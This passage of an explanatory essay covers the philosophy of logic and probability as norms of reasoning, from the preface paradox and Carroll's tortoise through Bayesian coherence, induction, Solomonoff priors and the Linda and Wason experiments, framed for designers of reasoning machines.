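This principle handles the zoo well, because the visitor can comply by giving up a premise, and the blue socks, because people can comply by never thinking about Elvis. But it fails on the preface. The writer of the 459-claim book believes every claim and disbelieves that they are all true, which the principle forbids. To comply, the writer would have to stop disbelieving something that has a 1% chance of being true, or give up claims that are each 99% likely. Giving up one claim wouldn't be enough, because the same problem arises for the other 458.

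Under a weaker principle, entailment is only a *reason* not to hold such a combination, and other reasons can outweigh it. The author's reasons for expecting a mistake could then outweigh it. But this seems too lenient in simple cases. Suppose you believe that Ann is at the museum or the concert, and that she isn't at the museum, but you disbelieve that she is at the concert. You have made a mistake, and it would be odd to say only that you ignored one reason among several.

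Steinberger lets the strength of the reason depend on context. It is almost as strict as "ought" when there are only a few premises, and it weakens when there are very many. The table supports this, since three claims of 99% each still leave a 97% chance that all are true. But the table also shows that the number of premises matters because of their probabilities. Three independent premises that were each 60% likely would all be true only about 22% of the time, so even a short valid argument can have an improbable conclusion. A reasoner therefore has to know how likely the premises are, which logic doesn't supply.

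Steinberger also thinks that the two sides have been answering different questions, because logic might provide norms in three senses:

- A *directive* guides a reasoner in deciding what to believe.
- An *evaluation* is a standard for whether a set of beliefs is correct, even if the reasoner has no way of telling.
- An *appraisal* is a basis for praising or blaming the reasoner.

In ethics, an act can be wrong even if the person who did it is not to blame. Steinberger imagines lending a bicycle to a friend, who dies in an accident while riding it. On a theory that judges acts by their actual consequences, lending the bicycle was wrong, but nobody would blame the lender. Similarly, a mathematician in 1950 who accepted the axioms but disbelieved Fermat's Last Theorem, which was not yet proved, had beliefs that could not all be true, but was not to blame.

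The strict principle survives the preface paradox if it is read as an evaluation, because the author's beliefs can't all be true and an ideal set of beliefs would contain no mistakes. Steinberger reads Harman as asking for directives, and Hartry Field, one of the main defenders of logic's role, as offering an evaluation. If that reading is correct, Harman and Field could both be right.

The distinction is useful for a designer, but it leaves Harman's problem largely unsolved. An engineer can use an evaluation to test a finished system, for example by searching its stated beliefs for contradictions, but the system itself needs directives for what to do when the search finds one.

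### Carroll's tortoise

Even a perfect directive does nothing if the reasoner merely agrees with it. The classic illustration is Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*, a short dialogue from 1895. It got no replies in Carroll's lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi's introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (2017), but philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a simple piece of geometry:

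- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles therefore asks it to accept another premise, (C): if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles adds (D): if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D as well, but not Z. Months later, Achilles is still writing in his notebook, which contains a thousand and one steps.

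The toy kernel would get stuck in the same way without its Apply rule. Suppose it has the theorems "if P, then Q" and P, and a programmer wants to derive Q. The programmer could add the axiom "if P, and if P then Q, then Q", which describes what Apply used to do. But the kernel would still have no way to derive anything from an "if" statement, including the new one. With Apply, it derives Q in one step without the extra axiom.

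Some readers conclude from the story that logic consists of rules as well as truths. Harman objected that the Tortoise could also accept the rule "from A and B, infer Z" and still refuse to infer Z. The Tortoise lacks a disposition to draw the conclusion. Harman added that inference in general requires such a disposition, so the story doesn't show that logic has a special role in reasoning.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the point to artificial minds in *Created Already In Motion* (2008), which distinguishes the data a mind stores from its "dynamics", the processes that operate on the data. A mind that contains "X" and "if X, then Y" needs a process that adds Y. Without one, it could no more produce Y than a rock could, however many premises were added. Yudkowsky concluded that a mind must have some of these processes running from the start.

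A processor executes Apply without needing another statement to justify doing so. A commenter on the essay replied that the Tortoise would now demand a second dynamic to run the first, then a third to run the second, and so on, but this treats a dynamic as another statement that must be accepted first.

### The adoption problem

In *The Question of Logic* (2024), which comes from a 1974 lecture, the philosopher Saul Kripke used Carroll's puzzle to argue that it is incoherent to talk of "adopting" a logic as people adopt a new scientific theory. W. V. O. Quine had suggested that people could change their logic in this way, and in 1968 Hilary Putnam proposed a new logic to make sense of quantum mechanics.

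Kripke's example is someone who can't see that a universal statement implies its instances. Fairbank and Hlobil (2025), in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, retell it as follows. This person believes that all ravens are black, and knows that there is a raven in a closed box, but has no idea what colour it is. A trusted friend explains that every universal statement implies each of its instances, and the person believes it. To use this principle, they would have to reason that:

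- every universal statement implies each of its instances;
- "All ravens are black" is a universal statement;
- so "All ravens are black" implies each of its instances.

But this is itself a step from a universal statement to an instance, which is exactly what the person can't do.

Romina Padró, who now publishes as Romina Birman, named this the *adoption problem* and defended it in a 2015 dissertation and in *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic* (Birman, 2023). People can't start reasoning by one of these basic principles just by accepting it, and those who already reason by it don't need to adopt it.

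Most critics agree that accepting the sentence isn't enough, but deny that this prevents people from changing their logic. Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, treat inference as a skill, which a coach could teach by correcting the person case by case until they made the inference unaided. Williamson, in *Accepting a Logic, Accepting a Theory*, also thinks that accepting a logic is largely a matter of acquiring dispositions, which evidence can change. He describes a child who has learned that any number divided by itself is 1, and that 0 divided by any number is 0. The child notices that these habits make 0/0 equal to both 1 and 0, and learns to restrict them. Williamson also recalls contemporaries at Oxford who, as far as he could tell, did take up a non-classical logic.

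Kripke's defenders can reply that coaching doesn't make the change rational, since a pill or a blow to the head might also give someone a new disposition. This reply seems too strict if the person had good reasons to seek out the coach, though it is harder to see how someone with no basic rules could have such reasons. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, think that Kripke's version of the adoption problem relies on assumptions one can resist, but that a different adoption problem remains for many basic principles.

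The problem may matter less for actual disputes about logic. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) argue that the regress doesn't arise for the rules people debate when they consider revising logic. Fairbank and Hlobil note that the problem concerns only adopting new principles, so it doesn't stop anyone from dropping an old one. Fiore (2022), in *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show*, likewise denies that the problem makes logic unrevisable.

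A programmer can add a rule to a machine without having to persuade it, so the dispute over rational adoption matters little here. Carroll's more basic point still applies. Designers must build the first rules in as operations, so they must choose those rules before the machine can reason about whether they are good. A machine could later replace its rules, but only if it already had a process for judging and installing new ones.

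This also limits what a written instruction can do for a language model. "Accept only valid inferences" affects the model's reasoning only to the extent that training has disposed it to follow such instructions and to recognise validity. Training is more like Devitt and Roberts's coaching. It can produce a reliable habit, though one that, unlike Apply, can have exceptions.

### Which logic should a designer choose?

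The organisers of the syllogism contest faced a small version of this choice. Nine of the 24 patterns on their list are valid only if "all roses are flowers" implies that some roses are flowers. Modern logic counts "all roses are flowers" as true even if there are no roses, so only the other 15 patterns are valid under it. If the contest had used modern logic, the lookup program that scored 100 would have needed that shorter list.

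Deeper disagreements concern "not". Suppose a mathematician derives a contradiction from the assumption that no number violates the Collatz conjecture. So it is not the case that no number violates it. Classical logicians conclude that some number does, because they always allow the step from "not not A" to A. *Intuitionistic* logicians reject that step as a general rule. They want a proof that something exists to provide a way of finding it, and here the mathematician has no idea which number it is.

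*Paraconsistent* logicians reject explosion instead. One of their systems, the Logic of Paradox, allows a statement to be both true and false. Suppose "Elizabeth owns a Honda" is both. Then "Elizabeth does not own a Honda" is also both, and "Elizabeth owns a Honda or the Moon is made of cheese" is at least true. But "the Moon is made of cheese" is only false, so step 4 can lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

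For the designer of a kernel, these positions are decisions about which functions to include:

| Rule | Classical | Intuitionistic | Logic of Paradox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From "not not A", create A | yes | no | yes |
| From A and "not A", create any statement | yes | yes | no |

The toy kernel has neither rule, so its designer would still have to decide. Lean users can derive the classical rule from the axiom Classical.choice, so a theorem's list of axioms shows whether its proof might depend on that rule.

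The Logic of Paradox avoids explosion, but it also makes the inference from "a Honda or a Saturn" and "not a Honda" to "a Saturn" invalid, because that inference has the same form as step 4. Its advocates even reject the kernel's Apply rule, which takes "if P, then Q" and P to Q.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* offers one reason to prefer a stronger logic. If two logics both preserve truth, the one that allows more inferences leads to more true beliefs. But critics of classical logic deny that all its inferences preserve truth, so this argument won't persuade them. Williamson would compare logics as scientists compare theories, by how simply and powerfully they account for what people already know. Field doubts that there is always a single right answer, because people choose norms to serve their goals, and several sets might serve those goals equally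 well.

Suppose a hospital database lists a patient as allergic to penicillin in one record and not allergic in another. In classical logic, a contradiction entails every statement, a principle called explosion. A program that applied classical rules to the whole database could therefore derive any dose for any other patient. A designer who wants to prevent this could use paraconsistent rules, which reject explosion. Another remedy, suggested by Harman's separation of logic from reasoning, is to keep classical logic as the account of what follows from what but stop the program from acting on everything it can derive. Tanaka argues that paraconsistent logicians should reject that separation. They have good reason to worry about it, since explosion is much less alarming if nobody has to believe the results.

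## Can the rules of probability supply what logic leaves out?

Logic shows that the hospital's two penicillin records can't both be right, but not which one to doubt. Probability can show how likely each is to be right. Suppose that one patient in ten is allergic, that the allergy clinic's record ("allergic") is wrong 1% of the time, and that the admission form ("not allergic") is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the clinic. Among 10,000 patients, 1,000 are allergic, and 99 of those would have this pair of records. Of the 9,000 who aren't allergic, 81 would have the same pair. So the probability that this patient is allergic is 99 ÷ 180, or 55%.

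The program doesn't have to delete a record, and the contradiction doesn't affect its conclusions about other patients. But the answer depends on the prior. If half of all patients were allergic, the same two records would give 92%.

*Bayesians* are people who think that good reasoning consists largely of handling degrees of belief in this way. They have to explain why anyone should obey the rules of probability and where the priors come from, and they have much better answers to the first question than to the second.

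### The rules, and an argument from betting

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists two core norms. One is coherence with the axioms of probability:

- No degree of belief is below 0.
- A claim that is true in every possible case gets 1.
- If two claims can't both be true, the degree of belief in "one or the other" is the sum of the degrees of belief in each.

It follows that confidence in a claim and confidence in its negation must add up to exactly 1.

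The other norm, *conditioning*, applies when new evidence arrives. The reasoner sets the probability of every possibility the evidence excludes to zero, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they total 1 again. In the mammogram example, a positive result excludes all the women who tested negative, and Bayes' rule gives the share of the remaining women who have cancer.

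The best-known argument for coherence goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937. It assumes that someone who is 70% confident of a claim will pay up to $70 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true. Take a person who is 70% confident of rain tomorrow and 50% confident of no rain. A bookmaker sells them both tickets:

| | It rains | It doesn't rain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ticket on rain, bought for $70 | +$30 | −$70 |
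| Ticket on no rain, bought for $50 | −$50 | +$50 |
| Total | −$20 | −$20 |

A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is a *Dutch book*. If the two confidences added up to less than 100%, the bookmaker could make a sure profit by buying the tickets instead of selling them. Anyone who violates the axioms is open to a Dutch book, but a coherent person is open to one only if the number of bets is infinite.

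One objection is that people can refuse to bet. They may also have good reasons to accept either of two bets, but not both. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. They might risk $2 on either bet, but if they took both, they might have to walk home.

The philosopher Alan Hájek noticed that the same prices can also guarantee the incoherent person a profit. If somebody *buys* both rain tickets from the incoherent person, the seller takes in $120 and pays out $100. Hájek argues that this doesn't favor incoherence, because people should accept bets that look better than fair as well as those that look exactly fair. A coherent person who is 60% confident of rain would therefore sell both tickets at those prices too, so incoherence brings no special advantage to make up for the danger of a sure loss.

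Ramsey's remarks suggest a reading of the argument that doesn't depend on bookmakers. The two tickets together are worth $100 whatever the weather. The incoherent person values them at $120 and a hundred-dollar bill at $100, so they value the same thing differently depending on how it is described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the argument reveals a defect in how such a person evaluates options, given substantial assumptions about how beliefs and preferences fit together. Those assumptions are questionable for people but much safer for a machine that chooses actions by multiplying probabilities by payoffs, because its designers have built in the connection between beliefs and preferences.

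Coherence is also extremely demanding. It requires full confidence in every logical truth, including those that nobody has proved.

### An argument from accuracy

Some Bayesians want a reason for coherence that has nothing to do with money. They start from the idea that a degree of belief should be close to the truth, where the ideal is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A common measure, the *Brier score*, squares the distance from the ideal for each claim and adds up the results. Lower is better in this version. The table compares the incoherent forecast with a coherent one:

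| Confidence in rain / no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% / 50% | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

The coherent forecast is more accurate whatever the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out the general theorem behind this result. For every incoherent set of degrees of belief, some coherent set is closer to the truth in every possible case, while coherent sets are never outperformed in this way.

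The theorem depends on how one measures distance. With plain distance as the score instead of its square, the two forecasts would tie at 0.8 if it rains and 1.2 if it doesn't, and no coherent forecast would beat the incoherent one in both cases. Defenders of the argument exclude plain distance because it rewards exaggeration. Someone who is 60% confident of rain would expect a better score from claiming 100%. That is a good reason to exclude it, but it relies on judging in advance that honest, coherent forecasts should score best.

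Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised a different objection. Suppose you know that a trick coin has a 70% chance of landing heads. You are 70% confident of heads but, carelessly, 60% confident of tails. You should lower tails to 30%, but that makes your forecast less accurate if the coin lands tails. Any change that improves accuracy however the coin lands also moves heads away from 70%, against the evidence. So the accuracy argument shows that something is wrong with your beliefs but not which one to change. The zoo visitor with three inconsistent beliefs about pangolins likewise couldn't use logic alone to decide which to give up.

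### Does conditioning always make sense?

A bookmaker can also exploit someone who plans to break the rule for new evidence. Suppose a person thinks that tomorrow morning has a 50% chance of being cloudy, and that rain is 60% likely if it is. But they plan to be only 40% confident of rain once they see the clouds. Tonight the bookmaker sells them three tickets at prices they consider fair:

- for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if it is cloudy and rains;
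- for $30, a ticket that pays $60 if it isn't cloudy;
- for $10, a ticket that pays $20 if it is cloudy.

The tickets cost $70 altogether. If the morning is clear, the second ticket pays $60 and the others are worthless, so the person loses $10. If it is cloudy, the third ticket pays $20 and the bookmaker buys back the first for $40, which the person now considers a fair price. The person again gets $60 and loses $10.

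The trick works only if the bookmaker knows the plan the night before, so it fails against somebody who changes their mind in the morning without having planned to. The argument therefore gives a reason not to adopt a different rule in advance, but it doesn't show that everyone must always condition. This limit makes little difference for a machine, since its updating rule is usually a program that somebody could read beforehand.

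Changing one's mind without new evidence also seems right in some cases. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity implied an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory didn't explain. He rightly became more confident of his theory. But astronomers had known about the oddity for at least fifty years, so Einstein had no new observation to condition on. Many Bayesians reply that he learned the logical fact that his theory implies the old data. That is plausible, but it means that Einstein had been uncertain about a logical truth, which the axioms don't allow.

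### Same evidence, different conclusions

Even a reasoner who follows both norms perfectly can draw almost any conclusion from the evidence. Suppose an urn contains red and white balls, and 3 of the first 9 draws are red. The reasoner could still assign almost any probability to the next ball being red.

One reasoner thinks that each draw has the same fixed chance *p* of being red, and at first considers every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. After the draws, this reasoner weights each value by p³(1 − p)⁶, which measures how well that value predicted what happened. The weighted average of *p* is 4/11. In general, after *r* red balls in *n* draws, this prior gives

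(r + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

This is Laplace's *rule of succession*. It amounts to adding one imaginary red ball and one imaginary white ball to the record.

Another reasoner is sure that the urn started with 10 red and 10 white balls and that nobody puts drawn balls back. Now 7 red and 4 white balls remain, so its answer is 7/11. A third thinks that every possible sequence of colours is equally likely.

| Prior | Red on the first draw | Red after 3 reds in 9 draws |
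| --- | --- | --- |
| Every fixed chance equally likely | 50% | 4/11, or 36% |
| 10 red and 10 white, not replaced | 50% | 7/11, or 64% |
| Every sequence equally likely | 50% | 50% |

All three reasoners are coherent, obey Bayes' rule and agreed about the first ball. But the shortage of red balls leads the first reasoner to expect fewer in future and the second to expect more. The third learns nothing, however many balls are drawn. So a prior has to include beliefs about how events are connected, as well as a starting probability for the next event. Those beliefs determine what the reasoner learns from what it observes.

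Some disagreements fade with more data. The logician Rudolf Carnap described a family of rules that, for two colours, estimate the chance of drawing red after r reds in n draws as (r + k) ÷ (n + 2k), where *k* measures how slowly the reasoner learns. Laplace's rule has k = 1. After 9 draws with 3 reds, it gives about 36%, while k = 100 gives 49%. After 900 draws with 300 reds, the estimates are about 33% and 36%. *Subjective Bayesians*, who allow any coherent prior, point to theorems that describe this kind of convergence. But the theorems hold only under certain starting conditions and don't specify how long convergence takes.

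A prior of zero can prevent convergence altogether. Six independent pieces of evidence that each favour a hypothesis ten to one will raise its probability from one in a million to about one half, but no amount of evidence will raise a prior of zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior and zero times anything is zero. The reasoner who was sure of 10 red balls has a worse problem if an eleventh appears. Their prior gave this event a probability of zero, so applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero.

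A designer cannot easily avoid assigning probability zero to things that are possible. The first reasoner spread their confidence evenly over infinitely many values of *p*, so each exact value, including one half, has probability zero. No number of draws can convince them that the chance is exactly one half, although they can become very confident that it is close.

*Objective Bayesians* want stricter rules for priors. Their traditional rule, the *principle of indifference*, gives two possibilities equal probability if you have no reason to favour either. That works for a six-sided die. But it gives conflicting answers if you know only that a square's sides are between 1 and 4 cm long and want the probability that they are less than 2 cm. If every length is equally likely, the probability is 1/3. The square's area is between 1 and 16 cm², and a side under 2 cm means an area under 4 cm², so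 if every area is equally likely, the probability is 3/15, or 1/5.

Harold Jeffreys and E. T. Jaynes looked for priors that don't depend on such choices. For the square, their approach spreads confidence evenly over the logarithm of the length, which gives 1/2. Using the logarithm of the area gives the same answer. This works well when the problem has a suitable symmetry, but a designer still has to decide which symmetries apply.

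### Hume's problem and Goodman's "grue"

The urn reasoners disagree about whether future draws will resemble past ones. In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what could justify the belief that the future will resemble the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. Bread has always been nourishing, so people expect the next loaf to nourish them. Pure logic can't justify this expectation, because a loaf that looks the same but is poisonous involves no contradiction. Appealing to experience would be circular, because the past success of relying on experience supports relying on it tomorrow only if the future resembles the past.

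Some philosophers accept the circularity. They argue that everyone has to use some basic rule, and that it is reassuring if the rule at least supports itself. But bad rules can pass this test too. A gambler who always expects the opposite of what has usually happened, and keeps losing, can argue that the rule has nearly always failed and so should work next time. *Occam's razor*, the advice to prefer simpler explanations, has the same problem. The essay *A Priori* observes that there seems to be no way to justify the razor except by appealing to it.

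Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that "the future will resemble the past" isn't even a definite assumption. Call an object *grue* if it is green and first observed before 2030, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the past observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue." But if all emeralds are green, those first dug up in 2031 will be green, and if all emeralds are grue, they will be blue.

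The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is more artificial than "green", because which word needs a date depends on which words we start with. Suppose people had grown up with "grue" and a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue if observed before 2030 and green otherwise. They would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before 2030 and bleen otherwise", so our word would seem to them to contain the date. Coherence doesn't help, because a coherent prior can favour either word.

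### No learner is best in every world

Computer scientists have a mathematical version of Hume's argument. Suppose a learner is trying to predict rain from two yes-or-no facts, and has seen three of the four possible combinations:

| Cloudy? | Windy? | Rain? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | no |
| no | yes | no |
| yes | no | no |
| yes | yes | ? |

Two complete tables fit these observations. In one it never rains, and in the other it rains when it is both cloudy and windy. Any prediction the learner makes for the last row will be right for one table and wrong for the other.

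The same is true whatever the first three rows contain. The 16 possible tables form eight pairs whose members differ only in the last row. A learner sees the same three rows for both members of a pair, so it makes the same prediction and gets exactly one right. Averaged over all 16 tables, every learner is right half the time, whatever its method.

David Wolpert's *no-free-lunch theorems*, from the 1990s, generalise this result. If every possible sequence of future events is equally likely, no learning method can be expected to do better than guessing. The third urn reasoner never learned because it had this prior.

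The table also illustrates Mitchell's 1980 point about inductive bias. A learner without such bias would favour neither of the two tables that fit the data, so it couldn't predict the unseen row.

The usual argument for preferring some learning methods to others is that the average over all possible tables is a poor guide to the actual world. With twenty yes-or-no facts instead of two, a table has over a million rows, and in nearly all possible tables the answers look like coin flips. Nobody could learn anything in a world like that, so a learner that expects simpler patterns has little to lose there and can gain a lot if the world has some structure.

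Neural networks seem to be biased toward simple patterns even before training. Even a single artificial neuron with two yes-or-no inputs shows this bias. The neuron multiplies each input (1 for yes, 0 for no) by a weight, adds a third number, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. If a programmer draws all three numbers at random from the same bell curve centred on zero, the neuron will answer "always yes" or "always no" about 55% of the time, although these are only two of the 16 possible truth tables. No choice of numbers will make it compute "yes if exactly one input is yes".

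Chris Mingard, Ard Louis and colleagues reported a similar preference in deep networks in 2025. When they weakened it, the networks got worse at predicting unseen rows of simple tables. This helps explain why neural networks learn well from real data, which usually contains simple patterns.

The reply that the world is structured is convincing in practice, but it doesn't refute Hume, because people infer that the world is structured from the fact that it has been so far. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald think that learning theory can still offer a more modest justification. Its theorems can guarantee that a method will do well provided that its model's assumptions are right. A designer can then at least state the assumptions on which the machine relies.

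### Solomonoff's universal prior

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that assumes very little. The tutorial *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* calls the resulting method the "best-we've-got-so-far recipe for finding truth". The method's hypotheses are all the programs a computer could run, and shorter programs get more weight.

Suppose the data are a string of 0s and 1s called *x*. Choose a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it random coin flips as its program. The prior probability of *x* is the chance that the output begins with *x*:

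M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p), over every program p whose output begins with x

The length is in bits, and the sum counts a program only once if adding bits to its end makes no difference. The reasoner divides M(x followed by 1) by M(x) to find the probability that the next bit is 1.

For example, suppose the data so far are 01010101. A 10-bit program might print this pattern forever, and a 20-bit program might print it for a while and then switch to all 1s. Both fit the data, but the first gets 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much weight. A program for "green until 2030, then blue" would also get less weight, because it needs extra bits for the date.

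Solomonoff's method guarantees a limit on its expected total error. Suppose the data come from any process whose probabilities a program could calculate, and the shortest such program has K bits. If we square the gap between Solomonoff's prediction and the true probability at each step, and add up the squares over the infinite future, the expected total is at most about 0.35 × K. If K is 1,000, the expected number of predictions that are off by more than ten percentage points is at most about 35,000 in total.

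The guarantee holds because the sum includes the true process, with a weight of about 2^(−K). More generally, as a reader commented on *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession*, the universal prior "dominates" any computable rule for assigning probabilities. That is, it always gives a sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the rule gives it. That fraction may be tiny, but it doesn't shrink as the data grow, so the evidence eventually makes up for it.

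The no-free-lunch theorems apply to Solomonoff's method too. Averaged over all sequences with equal weight, it does no better than guessing. It does well in worlds that a program can describe, but it learns quickly only if the program is short.

It also depends on the choice of computer. A programmer could build one with a short instruction for "grue" and none for "green", and on that machine the grue hypothesis would have more weight. The difference is limited because either computer can run a program that imitates the other. If that program has 100 bits, the two machines' priors differ by a factor of at most about 2¹⁰⁰. This makes no difference in the infinite long run, but 2¹⁰⁰ is more than a million million million million million, so it can matter a great deal for any amount of data that a real reasoner will see.

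Finally, no computer can calculate M(x) exactly. It would have to identify every program that ever produces *x*, and some programs run forever without printing anything more. Telling these apart from slow programs would require solving the halting problem. A computer can estimate M(x) by running more and more programs for longer and longer. The estimate will rise towards the correct value, but the computer can't determine how close the estimate is.

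Practical systems have to use a cruder measure of simplicity, and someone has to choose it. The web page *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem* gives an example that measures a number's simplicity by the length of its shortest expression in a small grammar. With only 1s, addition and multiplication, 12 is simpler than 11, since (1+1+1)×(1+1+1+1) uses seven 1s and 11 needs eight. By this measure, 256 is simple because it is a power of two. But the grammar has no way to express "the 256th prime", so primes don't count as simple. The discussion there compares choosing such a measure to making an aesthetic judgment, where people can argue and sometimes persuade one another.

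## Which human biases are errors, and which would a finite machine need?

Psychologists who score human reasoning also have to choose a norm to score it against. A cognitive bias is a departure from that norm, so a psychologist who picks the wrong norm will report a bias where none exists. Some of the habits that psychologists call biases are plain mistakes, but others may be sensible for a reasoner with little time or data. A machine has those limits too, so anyone who hopes to build one without human biases has to tell the two kinds apart.

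### Linda and the bank

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told 142 students about a fictional woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to choose the more probable of two statements:

- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

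Eighty-five percent of respondents chose the second statement, that Linda is a feminist bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement can't be more probable than the first. This *conjunction rule* follows from the axioms of probability. The probability that Linda is a bank teller is the sum of the probabilities that she is a feminist one and that she is a non-feminist one, and neither can be negative.

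Tversky and Kahneman thought that people were judging by resemblance, since Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a typical bank teller. They tried several ways of making the rule easier to see:

| Version of the question | Share who broke the rule |
| --- | --- |
| Choose the more probable statement | 85% |
| Rate each statement's probability from 1 to 9 | 82% |
| The same, but Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is an active feminist | 57% |
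| Choose which statement to bet on for a possible $10 | 56% |
| Ratings by graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36% |

Expertise in the subject didn't help much. Doctors ranked symptoms by how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung was to have them. Most ranked "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" above "partial paralysis", because shortness of breath is typical of the condition. Across five problems of this kind, doctors broke the rule 91% of the time.

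Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, attribute violations of the conjunction rule to the word "probable", which can also mean "plausible" or "supported by the evidence". Listeners normally assume that a speaker gives them information for a reason. If "probable" had its mathematical meaning, the description of Linda would be irrelevant, because the conjunction rule gives the same answer for any woman. So a sensible listener looks for another meaning. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom had broken the rule, to explain the word to an imaginary foreigner. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical.

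They then asked other students to imagine 200 women like Linda and estimate how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. In one study none of the 20 students broke the rule, and in another 3 of 23 did. Part of the improvement came from asking for estimates instead of rankings. But when the question mentioned the 200 women and asked for an estimate of Linda's "probability", 67% still broke the rule.

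This is good evidence that the word misleads people, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Tversky and Kahneman also ran a betting game that didn't use the word. A die with four green faces and two red ones would be rolled 20 times, and students would win $25 if the sequence they had chosen came up on successive rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't come up unless the shorter one does, so the shorter one is the better bet. Yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose the longer one, probably because the extra green made it look more typical of a mostly green die.

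### Four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the other famous test, the *selection task*, in 1966. Four cards on a table show A, K, 2 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its back?

Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so the answer is A and 7. Turning over the 2 is pointless because the rule allows an even number with either a vowel or a consonant. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, cite early results in which only 4% of people chose A and 7, while 46% chose A and 2 and 33% chose A alone.

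People do much better with some rules of the same form. When the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West gave students the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 21, 143 of 215 correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the underage person.

Oaksford and Chater think that people treat the card problem like a question about the world, such as whether eating tripe makes people sick. You could question someone who has eaten tripe (like the A card), someone who hasn't (K), someone who is sick (2) or someone who is healthy (7). Suppose you think it equally likely that tripe always causes sickness and that it has no effect. In Oaksford and Chater's model, the best person to question is the one whose answer will reduce your uncertainty most on average. They measure this reduction in bits, and here one bit would settle the question.

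The result depends on how common tripe-eating is and how often people get sick for other reasons. Here are the values when both figures are 10% and when both are 50%:

| Person to question | Matching card | Both 10% | Both 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has eaten tripe | A | 0.76 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Is sick | 2 | 0.16 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Is healthy | 7 | 0.05 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Hasn't eaten tripe | K | 0 bits | 0 bits |

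If few people eat tripe, a healthy person will almost certainly say they haven't eaten it, whether or not tripe is harmful, so you learn little by asking. Oaksford and Chater assume that the causes and effects people wonder about are usually rare. If so, the cards from most to least useful are A, 2, 7, K, which is also roughly their order from most to least often chosen.

But Wason asked about four particular cards, and nothing on the back of the 2 could make the rule false for them. Even numbers also aren't rare. If a fifth of the letters were vowels and half the numbers were even, the 7 would be worth 0.11 bits in the same model and the 2 only 0.02. Vindrola and Crupi (2022), in *Bayesians Too Should Follow Wason*, put the main competing analyses into one framework and conclude that none of them shows the usual choices to be rational without highly debatable extra assumptions. They are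 probably right about the cards, though Oaksford and Chater may still be right that the habit behind the wrong answer serves people well elsewhere.

### The arbitration problem

Psychologists can score any answer against many norms, and there seems to be no principled way to choose one. Dewey (2022) calls this general difficulty the *arbitration problem* in *Arbitrating norms for reasoning tasks*. For example, choosing cards A and 2 in Wason's selection task is wrong as logic but may be right as a search for information.

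The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (2008), in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, first published in 1981, warned against underestimating ordinary people, since the students who fail these tests go on to run a modern society's institutions. His argument, as *Rationality and reflective equilibrium* (1994) reconstructs it, is that norms of reasoning and human reasoning ability can't diverge, because the same intuitions about good reasoning determine both. A more refined version appeals to *reflective equilibrium*, the state people reach by adjusting their general principles and particular judgments until the two are consistent. If so, experiments could reveal slips, but not a faulty ability to reason.

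If Cohen is right, a machine could improve on human reasoning only by avoiding slips. But Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had already pointed out in 1980 that even after reflection, some people may accept the gambler's fallacy, the belief that black is due after a long run of red. Each spin of a fair roulette wheel is independent of earlier spins, so this belief is false however carefully people have thought about it.

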